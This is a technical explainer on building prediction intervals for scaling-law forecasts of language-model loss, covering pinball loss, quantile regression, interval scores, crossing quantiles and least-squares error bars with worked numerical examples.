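# Quantile regression and pinball loss for prediction intervals on scaling-law extrapolations

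## What does a scaling law predict, and what would an interval around it mean?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers of large language models rely on such formulas because they can usually afford to train a model only once at the largest sizes. They train a series of much smaller models, called pilot runs, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict what the big run should achieve. The prediction is usually a single number. A prediction interval instead gives a range and the probability that the new run will land within it, such as 80%. Quantile regression is one way to produce such a range. It estimates each end directly by minimising pinball loss, a measure of error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. How far to trust the range depends on what the formula predicts and how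 a real run can depart from it.

### Loss, compute and the formulas that link them

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C of roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. Downstream accuracy is the share of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly.

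The simplest scaling law is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here E is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, because text is never fully predictable. The term A·C^(−α) is the excess loss. Using ten times the compute multiplies this excess by 10^(−α), whatever the starting amount. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that this pattern holds only between an initial plateau, where a model has seen too little data to do better than guess, and the floor at E.

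Most recent work starts from a version with two inputs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

People call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained to test its conclusions. The A/N^α term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for stopping after a finite number of tokens. (A and α take different values here from those in the one-input formula.)

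The two formulas agree if each run splits its compute optimally between model size and data. With C fixed, D has to equal C/(6N), so a bigger model gets fewer tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) substitutes this expression for D, differentiates with respect to N, and sets the result to zero. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)) as C grows. The loss therefore follows the earlier power law with a floor, with αβ/(α+β) as its exponent.

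### A forecast with numbers

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to 240 of the original data points, recovered from a published figure, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These constants give a compute exponent of about 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 0.663.

Suppose a team has three pilot runs, each at the best split, that happen to fall exactly on this law. The team wants to know the loss of a run 1,000 times larger than the largest pilot.

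| Run | Training compute (FLOPs) | Excess loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 10^18 | 1.673 | 3.490 |
| Pilot | 10^19 | 1.110 | 2.927 |
| Pilot | 10^20 | 0.736 | 2.553 |
| Target | 10^23 | 0.215 | 2.032 |

The team can make a forecast from the pilot losses alone. Loss fell by 0.563 over the first tenfold step and by 0.374 over the second, a ratio of 0.663. If that ratio holds, the next three steps will lower the loss by 0.248, 0.164 and 0.109. Subtracting these drops from the last pilot loss, 2.553, gives a forecast of 2.03 for a model with about 29 billion parameters trained on 570 billion tokens.

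The same calculation is easier to see on log axes. On a linear axis running to 10^23, all three pilots would fall within the first thousandth of its length. On a logarithmic axis they are evenly spaced, and the target is three more factors of ten along, which is the extrapolation distance. If the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the excess loss, the law becomes a straight line of slope −α, since log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, and forecasting means extending that line. But the line is straight only after the floor E has been subtracted, and E is itself an estimate.

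Getting from loss to downstream accuracy takes another curve. The usual choice is a logistic function, which Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, write as

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constant b is the score from guessing, a is the maximum rise in accuracy above b, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy has made half that rise, and k sets the steepness (it is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). On a four-choice test with invented constants b = 0.25, a = 0.65, L₀ = 2.2 and k = −6, the largest pilot run scores 32%, not far above chance, and the target run should score about 73%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a part of the curve that no pilot run has reached.

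Many benchmarks do not follow the curve. Hu and colleagues note that some tasks level off with scale and others get worse. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They add that models with equal loss have equal capabilities only when the pretraining data stay the same.

### Where the error comes from

Forecasters of economic and business series have a standard list of the uncertainties their error bars leave out. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) names four sources of uncertainty: the random error term, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the historical data will continue. All four have counterparts in scaling laws.

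The first source of uncertainty is the parameters, because a finite set of pilot runs never determines E, A and α exactly. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original Chinchilla constants were off, largely because the fitting routine had stopped too early. The original and refitted constants both give a loss of 2.55 for the 10^20 pilot in the table, but they give 1.99 and 2.03 for the 10^23 run. Fits that are indistinguishable at one scale can therefore differ at another. On the invented accuracy curve, the gap in loss at 10^23 corresponds to a difference of three percentage points.

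Variation between repeated runs is the random part. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data, will end with slightly different losses. This affects both the target run, which the team will train only once, and the pilots used to forecast it. Changing the loss of the largest pilot in the table by 0.01 would have moved the forecast of 2.03 by 0.05 in the same direction. Careless tuning adds more scatter. Lourie and colleagues searched over hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, for models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law with 4 configurations per model size and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

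The formula may also be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla form describes its own original data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts held-out larger runs increasingly badly as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative form on 112 held-out high-compute runs and found an average error of 0.60%, compared with 3.9 times that for Chinchilla. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, identify two structural failures in the Chinchilla form. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero, although a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. It also cannot represent overfitting, where a bigger model does worse because it memorises a small dataset.

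Last, the data or the training recipe may change between the pilots and the target. Bryant and Liu treat any fit as conditional on one architecture family, one data distribution and one recipe, all of which the constants absorb. The change can also come after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains, so no curve from pretraining loss to capability could have predicted the difference between the two models.

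### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range for something fixed but unobserved, such as the exponent α or the height of the true curve at 10^23 FLOPs. It accounts for uncertainty in the parameters but assumes the formula is correct. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation. According to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), a prediction interval should ideally include every source of error, including doubt about whether the model was right and will stay right.

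With thousands of pilot runs, a confidence interval for the curve would shrink almost to nothing, but a prediction interval would not, because the new run's result would still depend on its random seed. Neither a bigger sample nor a better fit removes the risk that the formula stops holding somewhere beyond the data.

Published error bars on scaling laws are mostly of the narrower kind, and the more careful papers say so. *M3* (2026), on a generative model of financial-market activity, fits a law to 20 losses and gives a 90% interval of 5.07 to 5.53 for the loss floor. The interval assumes the formula is correct and leaves out variation between runs, because each configuration was run only once. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) gives 95% intervals for its average forecasting error that exclude variation between training seeds and uncertainty from fitting the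 laws. Treating either paper's intervals as a range for the next run would be overconfident.

A change of recipe is the hardest thing to account for in an interval. Pilot runs that share one recipe contain no information about how much a different recipe would change the result, so an interval built from them is at best a prediction interval for another run with the same recipe. To cover a change of recipe, one needs past cases in which the recipe changed, or a judgement about how much such changes tend to affect the result.

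### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

An interval's nominal level is the share of outcomes it is meant to contain. Its ends are quantiles. The quantile at level τ is the value below which a share τ of outcomes falls, so the quantiles at 0.1 and 0.9 bound a central 80% interval. Coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fall inside, and intervals are calibrated when coverage matches the nominal level. If a forecaster issues 80% intervals for 100 new runs and 62 results fall inside, coverage is 62%, and the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

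Coverage alone is easy to get. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, so an interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible result but is uninformative. If it is labelled an 80% interval, it is also miscalibrated, because it covers 100% of results. A calibrated interval can be nearly as useless. Suppose the 10th and 90th percentiles of all past scores on a benchmark are 0.28 and 0.81, and a forecaster gives that same range for every new model, regardless of size. About 80% of results will fall inside it as long as new models resemble the old ones as a group, but the range won't help anyone decide whether a particular run is worth its cost.

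These intervals lack sharpness, which means narrowness. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues) calls a weather forecast sharp if its intervals are shorter on average than those from a naive method such as quoting the historical climate. The rule for judging forecasts in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make intervals sharp by making them too short.

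In practice, prediction intervals tend to be too narrow. R-bloggers reports that nominal 95% intervals from one common family of time-series models covered only 71% to 87% of held-out outcomes. The general reason, according to Chatfield (1998) in *Prediction Intervals*, is that models forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data would suggest.

Checking coverage takes many outcomes, and there are few very large training runs. Suppose five independent runs finish, each with an 80% prediction interval. If the intervals are perfectly calibrated, all five results fall inside them only about one time in three. If true coverage is just 60%, that still happens about one time in thirteen, so five hits out of five are weak evidence that the intervals are calibrated.

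### Three directions of extrapolation

"Extrapolation" covers three different tasks in this literature, and the sources of error weigh differently in each.

One task is to forecast a later point in a run already under way. Hu and colleagues' forecaster uses the accuracies from the first 20% of a training run to predict the rest. The end of the run is then at most five times the compute already used, less than a factor of ten, and the seed, the data and usually the recipe stay the same. *Universal scaling law* (2026) handles both this task and the ordinary one by combining a law for the final loss with a curve shape that runs of different sizes share. It therefore predicts the loss at any point of a run of any size.

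Scaling laws were made to forecast larger runs from smaller ones, and their forecasts can be accurate. For a series of particle-physics models, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to runs of at most 3×10^18 FLOPs and then trained five more models with up to 113 times that compute. All five losses came within one percent of the forecast. However, one percent of the total loss is a looser standard than it sounds, because more compute can reduce only the excess loss. In the table above, one percent of the total would be 0.02, about a tenth of the excess loss at the target.

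The third task is to forecast later generations of models, from different teams or years, by their compute or release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six ways of doing this for models that act as agents. Some predict a benchmark score directly from compute or date, and others first predict an intermediate measure of general capability. Here the training recipe changes from one data point to the next, so the trend depends partly on how fast recipes improved over the period the data cover, and that rate can change. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found a break in the series in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it. A line fitted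 to the earlier models would be off by about 0.13 one year after the break, and the scatter of those models around the line would not have indicated that the trend was about to change.

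## How does pinball loss turn data into quantiles?

Quantile regression estimates the two ends of an 80% prediction interval, the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, by finding the forecast with the lowest average pinball loss for each. That forecast is itself the quantile, so there is no need to assume that errors follow a normal distribution and calculate the quantiles from its estimated centre and spread.

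### A lopsided measure of error

Write q for the forecast, y for the result and τ for the quantile level. The pinball loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is at least q
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.5, results above and below the forecast have equal weight, and the pinball loss is half the absolute error. At τ = 0.9, the weights differ by a factor of nine. A result 0.01 above the forecast adds a loss of 0.009, while a result 0.01 below it adds 0.001. The forecast that minimizes the average loss is therefore high, and the weights determine how high.

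Suppose a forecaster raises q by a tiny amount δ, and let F(q) be the probability that the result falls at or below q. In those cases the pinball loss goes up by (1 − τ)δ. In the remaining cases, with probability 1 − F(q), it goes down by τδ. The average change is

(1 − τ)F(q)δ − τ(1 − F(q))δ = (F(q) − τ)δ

*The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) gets the same result by differentiating the average pinball loss. The slope is F(q) − τ, where F(q) is the share of outcomes below the forecast q. The slope is negative when that share is less than τ and positive when it is greater, so the loss is smallest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. The argument doesn't assume any particular shape for the distribution.

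For example, with τ = 0.9 and benchmark scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, four candidate forecasts have the following total pinball losses:

| Forecast q | From scores above q | From scores below q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.180 | 0.008 | 0.188 |
| 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.113 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.088 |

At q = 0.60, most of the total loss comes from the one score above the forecast. Raising the forecast to 0.70 eliminates that score's loss and adds only 0.04 from the four lower scores. Raising it further only increases the total. Minimizing the total loss at τ = 0.5 instead gives 0.55, the median.

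With five scores, every level above 0.8 gives the largest score, so the 0.98 quantile would also be 0.70. This is one reason intervals fitted to a few runs tend to cover too little. More data helps, but less so for high quantiles, because few results fall in the tail. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) gives the standard deviation of an empirical τ-quantile from M results as about √(τ(1 − τ)) / (√M·f), where f is the probability density at the quantile. For 100 normally distributed results with standard deviation σ, this is 0.13σ for the median, 0.17σ for the 0.9 quantile and 0.29σ for the 0.98 quantile.

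### From a number to a line

Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. Their method replaces the single forecast q with a function of the inputs. For a scaling law the simplest choice is a straight line in the logarithm of compute,

q_τ(C) = a_τ + b_τ·log₁₀C

and the fit selects the a_τ and b_τ that minimise the sum of the pinball losses over all the runs. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) gives the general version, in which the inputs first pass through a fixed set of curves so that the fitted quantile can bend. The sum is convex in the coefficients, so a fitting routine cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It does have a kink wherever a run lies exactly on the line, and some applications smooth the kink out to make fitting easier.

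Fitting the line twice, at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, gives an 80% interval for any amount of compute. Each line has its own slope, so the interval can widen or narrow as compute grows. An ordinary least-squares fit with a constant error term has the same scatter around its line at every scale.

As in the earlier argument, sliding the whole line up raises the total loss by (1 − τ) for every run below it and lowers it by τ for every run above, so at the best fit about a share τ of the runs lie on or below the line. That share holds over the dataset as a whole. If the true quantile is not a straight line, the fitted 0.9 line might lie above all of the small runs but only 80% of the large ones, which are closest to the target, and still have the right coverage overall.

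### The level as a ratio of costs

Any forecaster who has to commit to one number can read τ as a statement about the cost of errors. Suppose each point by which the forecast exceeds the result costs an amount c_over, and each point by which it falls short costs c_under. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at

τ = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

A planner who has promised customers a benchmark score might lose three times as much per point by overestimating the run as by underestimating it. The right level is then 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so on the five scores above, the planner should forecast 0.52, a little under the median. Low levels lower the forecast because they weight overestimates more heavily, and high levels do the opposite, as *A Novel Smoothed Loss and Penalty Function for Noncrossing Composite Quantile Estimation* (2019) explains.

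The direction reverses if the planner forecasts the model's loss in predicting text, where lower is better. Overestimating the run's performance then means forecasting too low a loss, so the planner should use τ = 0.75.

This interpretation assumes that the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, which isn't true of many decisions about large runs. If a run is worth paying for only when the model passes some threshold, a near miss is as bad as a large one, and the planner needs the probability of passing. The planner can get that probability from a full set of quantiles, but not from a single one.

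### Scoring both ends of an interval

Pinball loss can also measure how good an interval was once the result is known. Let the interval have nominal level 1 − α, so that its lower end l is the forecast for the α/2 quantile and its upper end u is the forecast for the 1 − α/2 quantile. If the result y falls inside, the pinball losses of the two ends add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

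If y falls below l by a distance d, the sum is

(1 − α/2)d + (α/2)(u − l + d) = (α/2)(u − l) + d

and a miss above u gives the same expression. Multiplying by 2/α turns the sum into the interval score:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α)·d

where d is zero if there was no miss. The first term is the width and the second is a penalty for missing. Lower scores are better, and the true quantiles give the lowest score on average.

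For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and the penalty is ten times the distance by which the result misses the interval. Suppose a team forecasts that a model's accuracy will be between 0.68 and 0.78. If the result is 0.75, the interval score is 0.10. If the result is 0.66, it is 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30. An interval from 0.63 to 0.83 would have scored 0.20 either way. The narrower interval therefore does better unless it misses by more than 0.01.

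The score and coverage can rank forecasts differently. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) applied the score to one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, whose intervals were about equally wide on average. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of the outcomes and KCDE's covered 100%, so SARIMA was closer to the nominal level. SARIMA still had the worse score, because the outcomes outside its intervals added penalties that KCDE did not incur. Large training runs usually provide a few dozen outcomes at most, so it makes sense to look at both measures.

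### Training one model for every level

"Expected pinball loss" can mean the average loss over outcomes at a single quantile level τ. This average has slope F(q) − τ. *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the phrase for an average over quantile levels. Minimising the average over levels trains one model to predict every quantile.

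The method only needs to add the level τ as an input to an ordinary network, which then computes f(x, τ), where x describes the run. Each time training uses a run, the program draws a new τ at random between 0 and 1, calculates the pinball loss of f(x, τ) at that level, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Over many passes, each run contributes at many different levels. After training, f(x, 0.1) and f(x, 0.9) give an 80% interval, and f(x, 0.05) and f(x, 0.95) give a 90% interval, without retraining.

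A forecast of every quantile is equivalent to a full probability distribution, and the usual way to score one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y the result,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} jumps from 0 to 1 at the result y, and the CRPS measures how far the forecast distribution is from that step. The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged evenly over all levels, so a network trained on evenly drawn levels minimises half its CRPS. Bracher and colleagues approximate the score with 23 quantiles, the number that a COVID-19 forecast hub asked teams to submit.

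The CRPS is in the same units as the result. If the forecast is a single number, q is the same at every level and the weights average one half, so doubling the average pinball loss gives the absolute error. A team can therefore compare a distribution for a benchmark score with a point forecast. A CRPS of 0.02 is equivalent to a point forecast that misses by two percentage points.

#### Why other levels can help with one

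Someone who wants only the 0.9 quantile may still benefit from training for other quantiles as well. Narayan and colleagues show with an asymptotic (large-sample) analysis that doing so can give a less noisy estimate of a single quantile than training for it alone on the same amount of data.

Statisticians have long known of a similar effect in samples without inputs. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a forerunner of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a uniform distribution with unknown ends. The midpoint between the smallest and largest values in a sample is a better estimate of the median than the sample's middle value, with a third of the variance when there are five draws. The extremes contain information about the median because the distribution has a known shape. A network that has to vary smoothly with τ can use a weaker version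 of the same information, since results that help to place the 0.8 quantile also provide some information about the 0.9 quantile.

The gain from combining losses across quantile levels depends on how much the levels have in common. *Penalized regression with multiple loss functions and selection by vote* (2020) considers the favourable case in which every quantile line has the same slope. Combining the losses at many evenly spaced levels then estimates that slope with close to the lowest variance that large-sample theory allows. If the tails behave differently from the middle, combining the losses introduces bias.

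The 2021 experiments show both effects. In one simulation, Narayan and colleagues estimated a median curve from data with three kinds of noise, drawing quantile levels either evenly between 0 and 1 or nearly all at 0.5. The numbers below are mean squared errors averaged over repeated simulations.

| Noise | Training examples | Levels drawn evenly | Levels nearly all at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, symmetric | 100 | 0.456 | 0.633 |
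| Low, symmetric | 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.078 |
| High, symmetric | 100 | 6.973 | 7.568 |
| High, symmetric | 1,000 | 4.330 | 1.281 |
| High, skewed | 100 | 3.796 | 2.557 |
| High, skewed | 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.415 |

Sampling evenly helped when the noise was low, or when data were scarce and the noise was symmetric. It more than doubled the error in some cases where the noise was skewed, or where data were plentiful and very noisy.

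Results on real data were also mixed. For air pollution in Beijing, even sampling and single-level training did about equally well at the 0.9 quantile, with test pinball losses of 14.85 and 14.91. At the 0.99 quantile, even sampling did worse, at 2.95 against 2.70, which is not surprising because only one draw in a hundred is above 0.99. As a compromise, Narayan and colleagues suggest drawing levels from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the target. This achieved losses of 13.94 at the 0.9 quantile and 2.71 at the 0.99 quantile. Drawing levels evenly is therefore a questionable default for a quantile as high as 0.98.

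### Quantiles that cross

Minimising pinball loss does not by itself keep the quantiles in order. Narayan and colleagues describe a delivery service that tells a customer there is a 90% chance of arrival within 38 minutes and an 80% chance of arrival within 40. The two statements cannot both be right. Fitting different quantile levels separately can easily produce such a pair, because neither fit constrains the other.

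Extrapolation makes crossing more likely, since two straight lines with different slopes must meet somewhere. Suppose a team has repeated its pilot runs with several seeds, up to 10^20 FLOPs, and fitted lines to the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of the models' loss. The 0.9 line is above the 0.1 line by 0.024 at 10^18 FLOPs, 0.018 at 10^19 and 0.012 at 10^20, so nothing looks wrong within the range of the pilot runs. But the gap shrinks by 0.006 for every factor of ten in compute, so the lines meet at 10^22. At a target of 10^23, the supposed upper end of the interval is 0.006 below the lower end.

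The quantiles predicted by a flexible model can cross even inside the range of its data. In one of the 2021 simulations, a neural network trained over all quantile levels had at least one crossing among its 99 predicted quantiles at 37.9% of test inputs. On another task, this happened at 0.3% of test inputs.

#### Remedies

*Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to prevent predicted quantiles from crossing. Penalizing crossing during training makes it rarer but does not rule it out. Sorting the predicted quantiles afterwards always puts them in order and can improve accuracy. A last layer with positive parameters also guarantees the order, but only for quantile levels fixed in advance, so it does not suit a network that takes τ as an input.

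Sorting the quantiles or forcing the gap between them to be positive would not fix the extrapolation above. After sorting, the interval has zero width at 10^22 and a width of 0.006 at 10^23, which implausibly implies that uncertainty disappears and then returns. Fitting a line to the logarithm of the gap keeps the gap positive and gives a valid interval about 0.004 wide at 10^23, but that width comes from the choice of a logarithm, and no run near the target has tested it.

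Narayan and colleagues' own remedy for crossing is the deep lattice network. A lattice is a look-up table with interpolation. With one input, the table stores output values at several points along the input's range, and the function joins them with straight lines. With more inputs, the table becomes a grid. Training adjusts the stored values but keeps each one at least as large as its neighbour at the next lower τ, so the function never decreases as τ rises and its quantiles cannot cross. Stacking several such layers keeps this property, because a non-decreasing function of a non-decreasing function is non-decreasing. The output can still rise or fall with the other inputs.

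A lattice can also be fit with less data if it has only two table entries along τ and a learned curve for interpolating between them. Every predicted distribution is then a shifted and stretched copy of one shape, which is still learned from the data.

On the four simulated tasks in the 2021 paper, the ordered lattice had or tied for the lowest error. It was also best or tied on three of four real datasets, and a method based on decision trees did best on the fourth. Erdmann and colleagues adapted lattices to hourly forecasts of sunlight up to 36 hours ahead. The number of table entries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they first compressed four days of past data with an ordinary recurrent network. The constrained forecasts were at least as good as the unconstrained ones.

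These tests show that keeping quantiles in order reduces accuracy only slightly. They are less informative about extrapolation, because a lattice covers a bounded range of inputs. If the largest pilot run used 10^20 FLOPs and the lattice's table extends to 10^23, some of its entries have no data from any run. The ordering condition limits the values of those entries but does not determine them.

### Low pinball loss with poor calibration

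The true quantiles have the lowest average pinball loss, and they are also calibrated. In *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, Steinwart and Christmann (2011) bound how far a forecast can be from the true quantile if its average pinball loss over the whole population is close to the minimum. Their result requires mild assumptions about the distribution, and it gives some support to the idea that a model with a low pinball loss is close to calibrated.

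However, the average pinball loss must be very close to its minimum to ensure accurate coverage. With normal errors, a correct 0.9 quantile has an average pinball loss of 0.1755σ. A forecast with only 85% of outcomes below it has a loss of 0.181σ, about 3% more. At 80% coverage the increase is 12%. A model with 85% coverage at a nominal 90% could therefore have a lower pinball loss than a calibrated model if it had 5% less scatter around its predictions. The relationship between loss and coverage also varies across inputs, because near the true quantile the squared error in coverage is roughly 2f times the excess pinball loss, where f is again the density. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) uses a similar approximation to argue for weighting the pinball loss by density when the aim is correct coverage at each input.

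*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2021) raises a stronger objection, about finite datasets. It proves that for any model perfectly calibrated on a dataset, there is another with lower pinball loss at every quantile level on the same data but worse calibration. The proof, in the paper's appendix, changes the forecast at a single data point. For example, suppose nine of ten runs have results below their 0.9-quantile forecasts and one has a result above. Raising that run's forecast until it just exceeds the result lowers the pinball loss, because it removes the most heavily penalized error, but it also moves coverage on the data from 90% to 100%.

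The trick requires a model that can change one forecast without disturbing the rest, such as a large neural network. A straight line fitted to dozens of runs is not flexible enough. Chung and colleagues trained a large network on simulated data and found that its pinball loss on test data kept falling while its calibration got worse and its intervals became narrower than the true noise justified. Stopping training when validation loss was lowest did not prevent this.

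Their main remedy for neural networks gives calibration a separate term:

combined loss = (1 − λ)·(calibration term) + λ·(width term)

The calibration term is zero when the observed share of results below the forecast equals τ. If the share is too small, the term is the total distance from the forecast to the results above it, divided by the number of results, and reducing it pushes the forecast up. If the share is too large, the term uses the results below the forecast instead, and reducing it pushes the forecast down. The width term applies only when an interval covers more than its nominal level, so training does not shorten intervals that are already too short. The user explicitly sets the balance between calibration and sharpness through λ.

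Chung and colleagues compared the combined loss with pinball loss on eight standard regression datasets. When both methods used the same random batches, the combined loss gave a lower average calibration error on seven of them. On a dataset of concrete strengths, the error fell from 9.8 percentage points to 6.6, and the 95% intervals became two and a half times as wide. In the main comparison, the network trained on the combined loss predicted quantiles that were better calibrated on average, but it had a higher pinball loss, the traditional measure of accuracy, on all eight datasets.

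They also trained networks on the interval score, averaged over all nominal levels. This score is pinball loss weighted by 2/α, which is 50 for the quantiles at 0.02 and 0.98 but only 2 at the median, so the tails count far more than in ordinary training over all levels.

Any of these losses can also be used with training batches built from similar examples instead of random ones. On seven of the eight datasets, this improved the average calibration of the network trained on pinball loss. For scaling laws, the natural equivalent would be to group runs by compute, which would discourage a fit that covers too many small runs and too few large ones.

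The best results came from a method that doesn't use pinball loss. It fits an ordinary model for the average, collects the errors of training examples with similar inputs, takes the quantiles of those errors, and trains a second model to predict them. On all eight datasets it was better calibrated than the network trained on pinball loss, and on seven it also had a lower pinball loss on test data. This suggests that overfitting caused at least part of the network's trouble, which weakens the case against pinball loss as a training objective. The method has a different problem with scaling laws, because a run 1,000 times larger than any pilot has no training examples with similar inputs.

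## How do fitted curves and Bayesian methods put error bars on an extrapolation?

Any interval for a run far larger than the pilots depends on an assumption about how results change with scale. Quantile regression assumes a shape for each quantile line. The more established methods assume more, usually a formula for the curve and a form for the scatter around it. These extra assumptions let them produce an interval from a handful of runs.

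### The usual point fit

Most published scaling laws begin as a single best curve, and Bryant and Liu fit theirs in a typical way. For each run they take the residual r, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss, so a residual of 0.05 is an error of about 5%. They then look for the constants that minimise the total Huber loss. With a threshold c, the Huber loss of a residual is

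- r²/2 if |r| is at most c
- c(|r| − c/2) if |r| is larger

With the threshold c set to 0.05, the Huber loss is quadratic for small residuals, as in least squares, and linear for large ones, with the same slope on both sides, as in pinball loss at τ = 0.5. A run 0.2 from the curve adds 0.00875 to the total, where half its square would add 0.02, so one badly tuned run has less influence on the fit. The fitted curve is therefore a compromise between a mean and a median, and it describes only the centre of the results.

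This total can have false minima, unlike the total for a straight quantile line. Bryant and Liu's routine therefore starts from 30 random points, with E between 0.5 and 3.0 and exponents between 0.1 and 0.7, and keeps the best result. One alternative formula, with nested exponentials, needed 200 starts. The routine produces one set of constants and one forecast, so the error bars have to come from a further step.

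### Least squares

The textbook error bar applies when the law is a straight line. Suppose the team knows the floor E. Let y be the natural logarithm of the excess loss and x the base-10 logarithm of compute, and assume that runs scatter around the line with the same standard deviation σ at every scale. For n pilot runs with average x̄, let Sxx be the sum of the squared distances of their x values from x̄. The gap between a new run at x* and the forecast for it then has variance

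σ²(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx)

The 1 comes from the scatter of the new run, the 1/n from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the target is from the middle of the data.

With six pilot runs at half-decade steps from 10^18 to 10^20.5 FLOPs and a target of 10^23, the average log10 compute x̄ is 19.25 and Sxx is 4.375. The target is 3.75 above the average, so the three terms are 1, 0.17 and 3.21. They add up to 4.38, and the square root is 2.09. Six runs and two fitted constants leave four degrees of freedom for estimating σ, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. This gives a half-width of 5.8σ. The table compares it with the half-width at other scales and with the confidence interval for the line, which leaves out the 1.

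| Compute (FLOPs) | Extrapolation distance (factors of ten) | 95% half-width for the line | 95% half-width for a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19.25 | Centre of the data | 1.1σ | 3.0σ |
| 10^20.5 | 0 | 2.0σ | 3.4σ |
| 10^21.5 | 1 | 3.2σ | 4.2σ |
| 10^23 | 2.5 | 5.1σ | 5.8σ |

If σ is 0.01, or 1% of the excess loss, the half-width at the target is about 6% of the excess. For the refitted Chinchilla law used earlier, that gives an interval from 2.020 to 2.045.

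At the target, uncertainty in the slope accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance, so more pilot data would help. Repeating all six runs with new seeds would reduce the half-width to 3.7σ. Adding a single run at 10^21.5 FLOPs would reduce it only to 4.1σ and take about seven times as much compute as the repeats, but it could also reveal that the line is starting to bend.

#### When the formula is wrong

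These widths are correct only if the formula is correct. Zhao and Ren give the same caveat about their own example, a 90% band that widens with extrapolation distance around synthetic pilot runs. Their band is a confidence interval because it is for the average log excess loss, and it assumes that the floor is known and the power law holds.

In practice the floor is unknown. Suppose the six pilots fall exactly on the refitted Chinchilla law, whose floor is 1.817, but the team sets the floor E to 1.70. The points then curve, but they all lie within 0.7% of the best straight line, so ordinary scatter would hide the curvature. The fit forecasts a loss of 1.985 for the target, with a 95% interval from 1.975 to 1.995. The true value is 2.032, so the forecast is off by nearly five times the interval's half-width.

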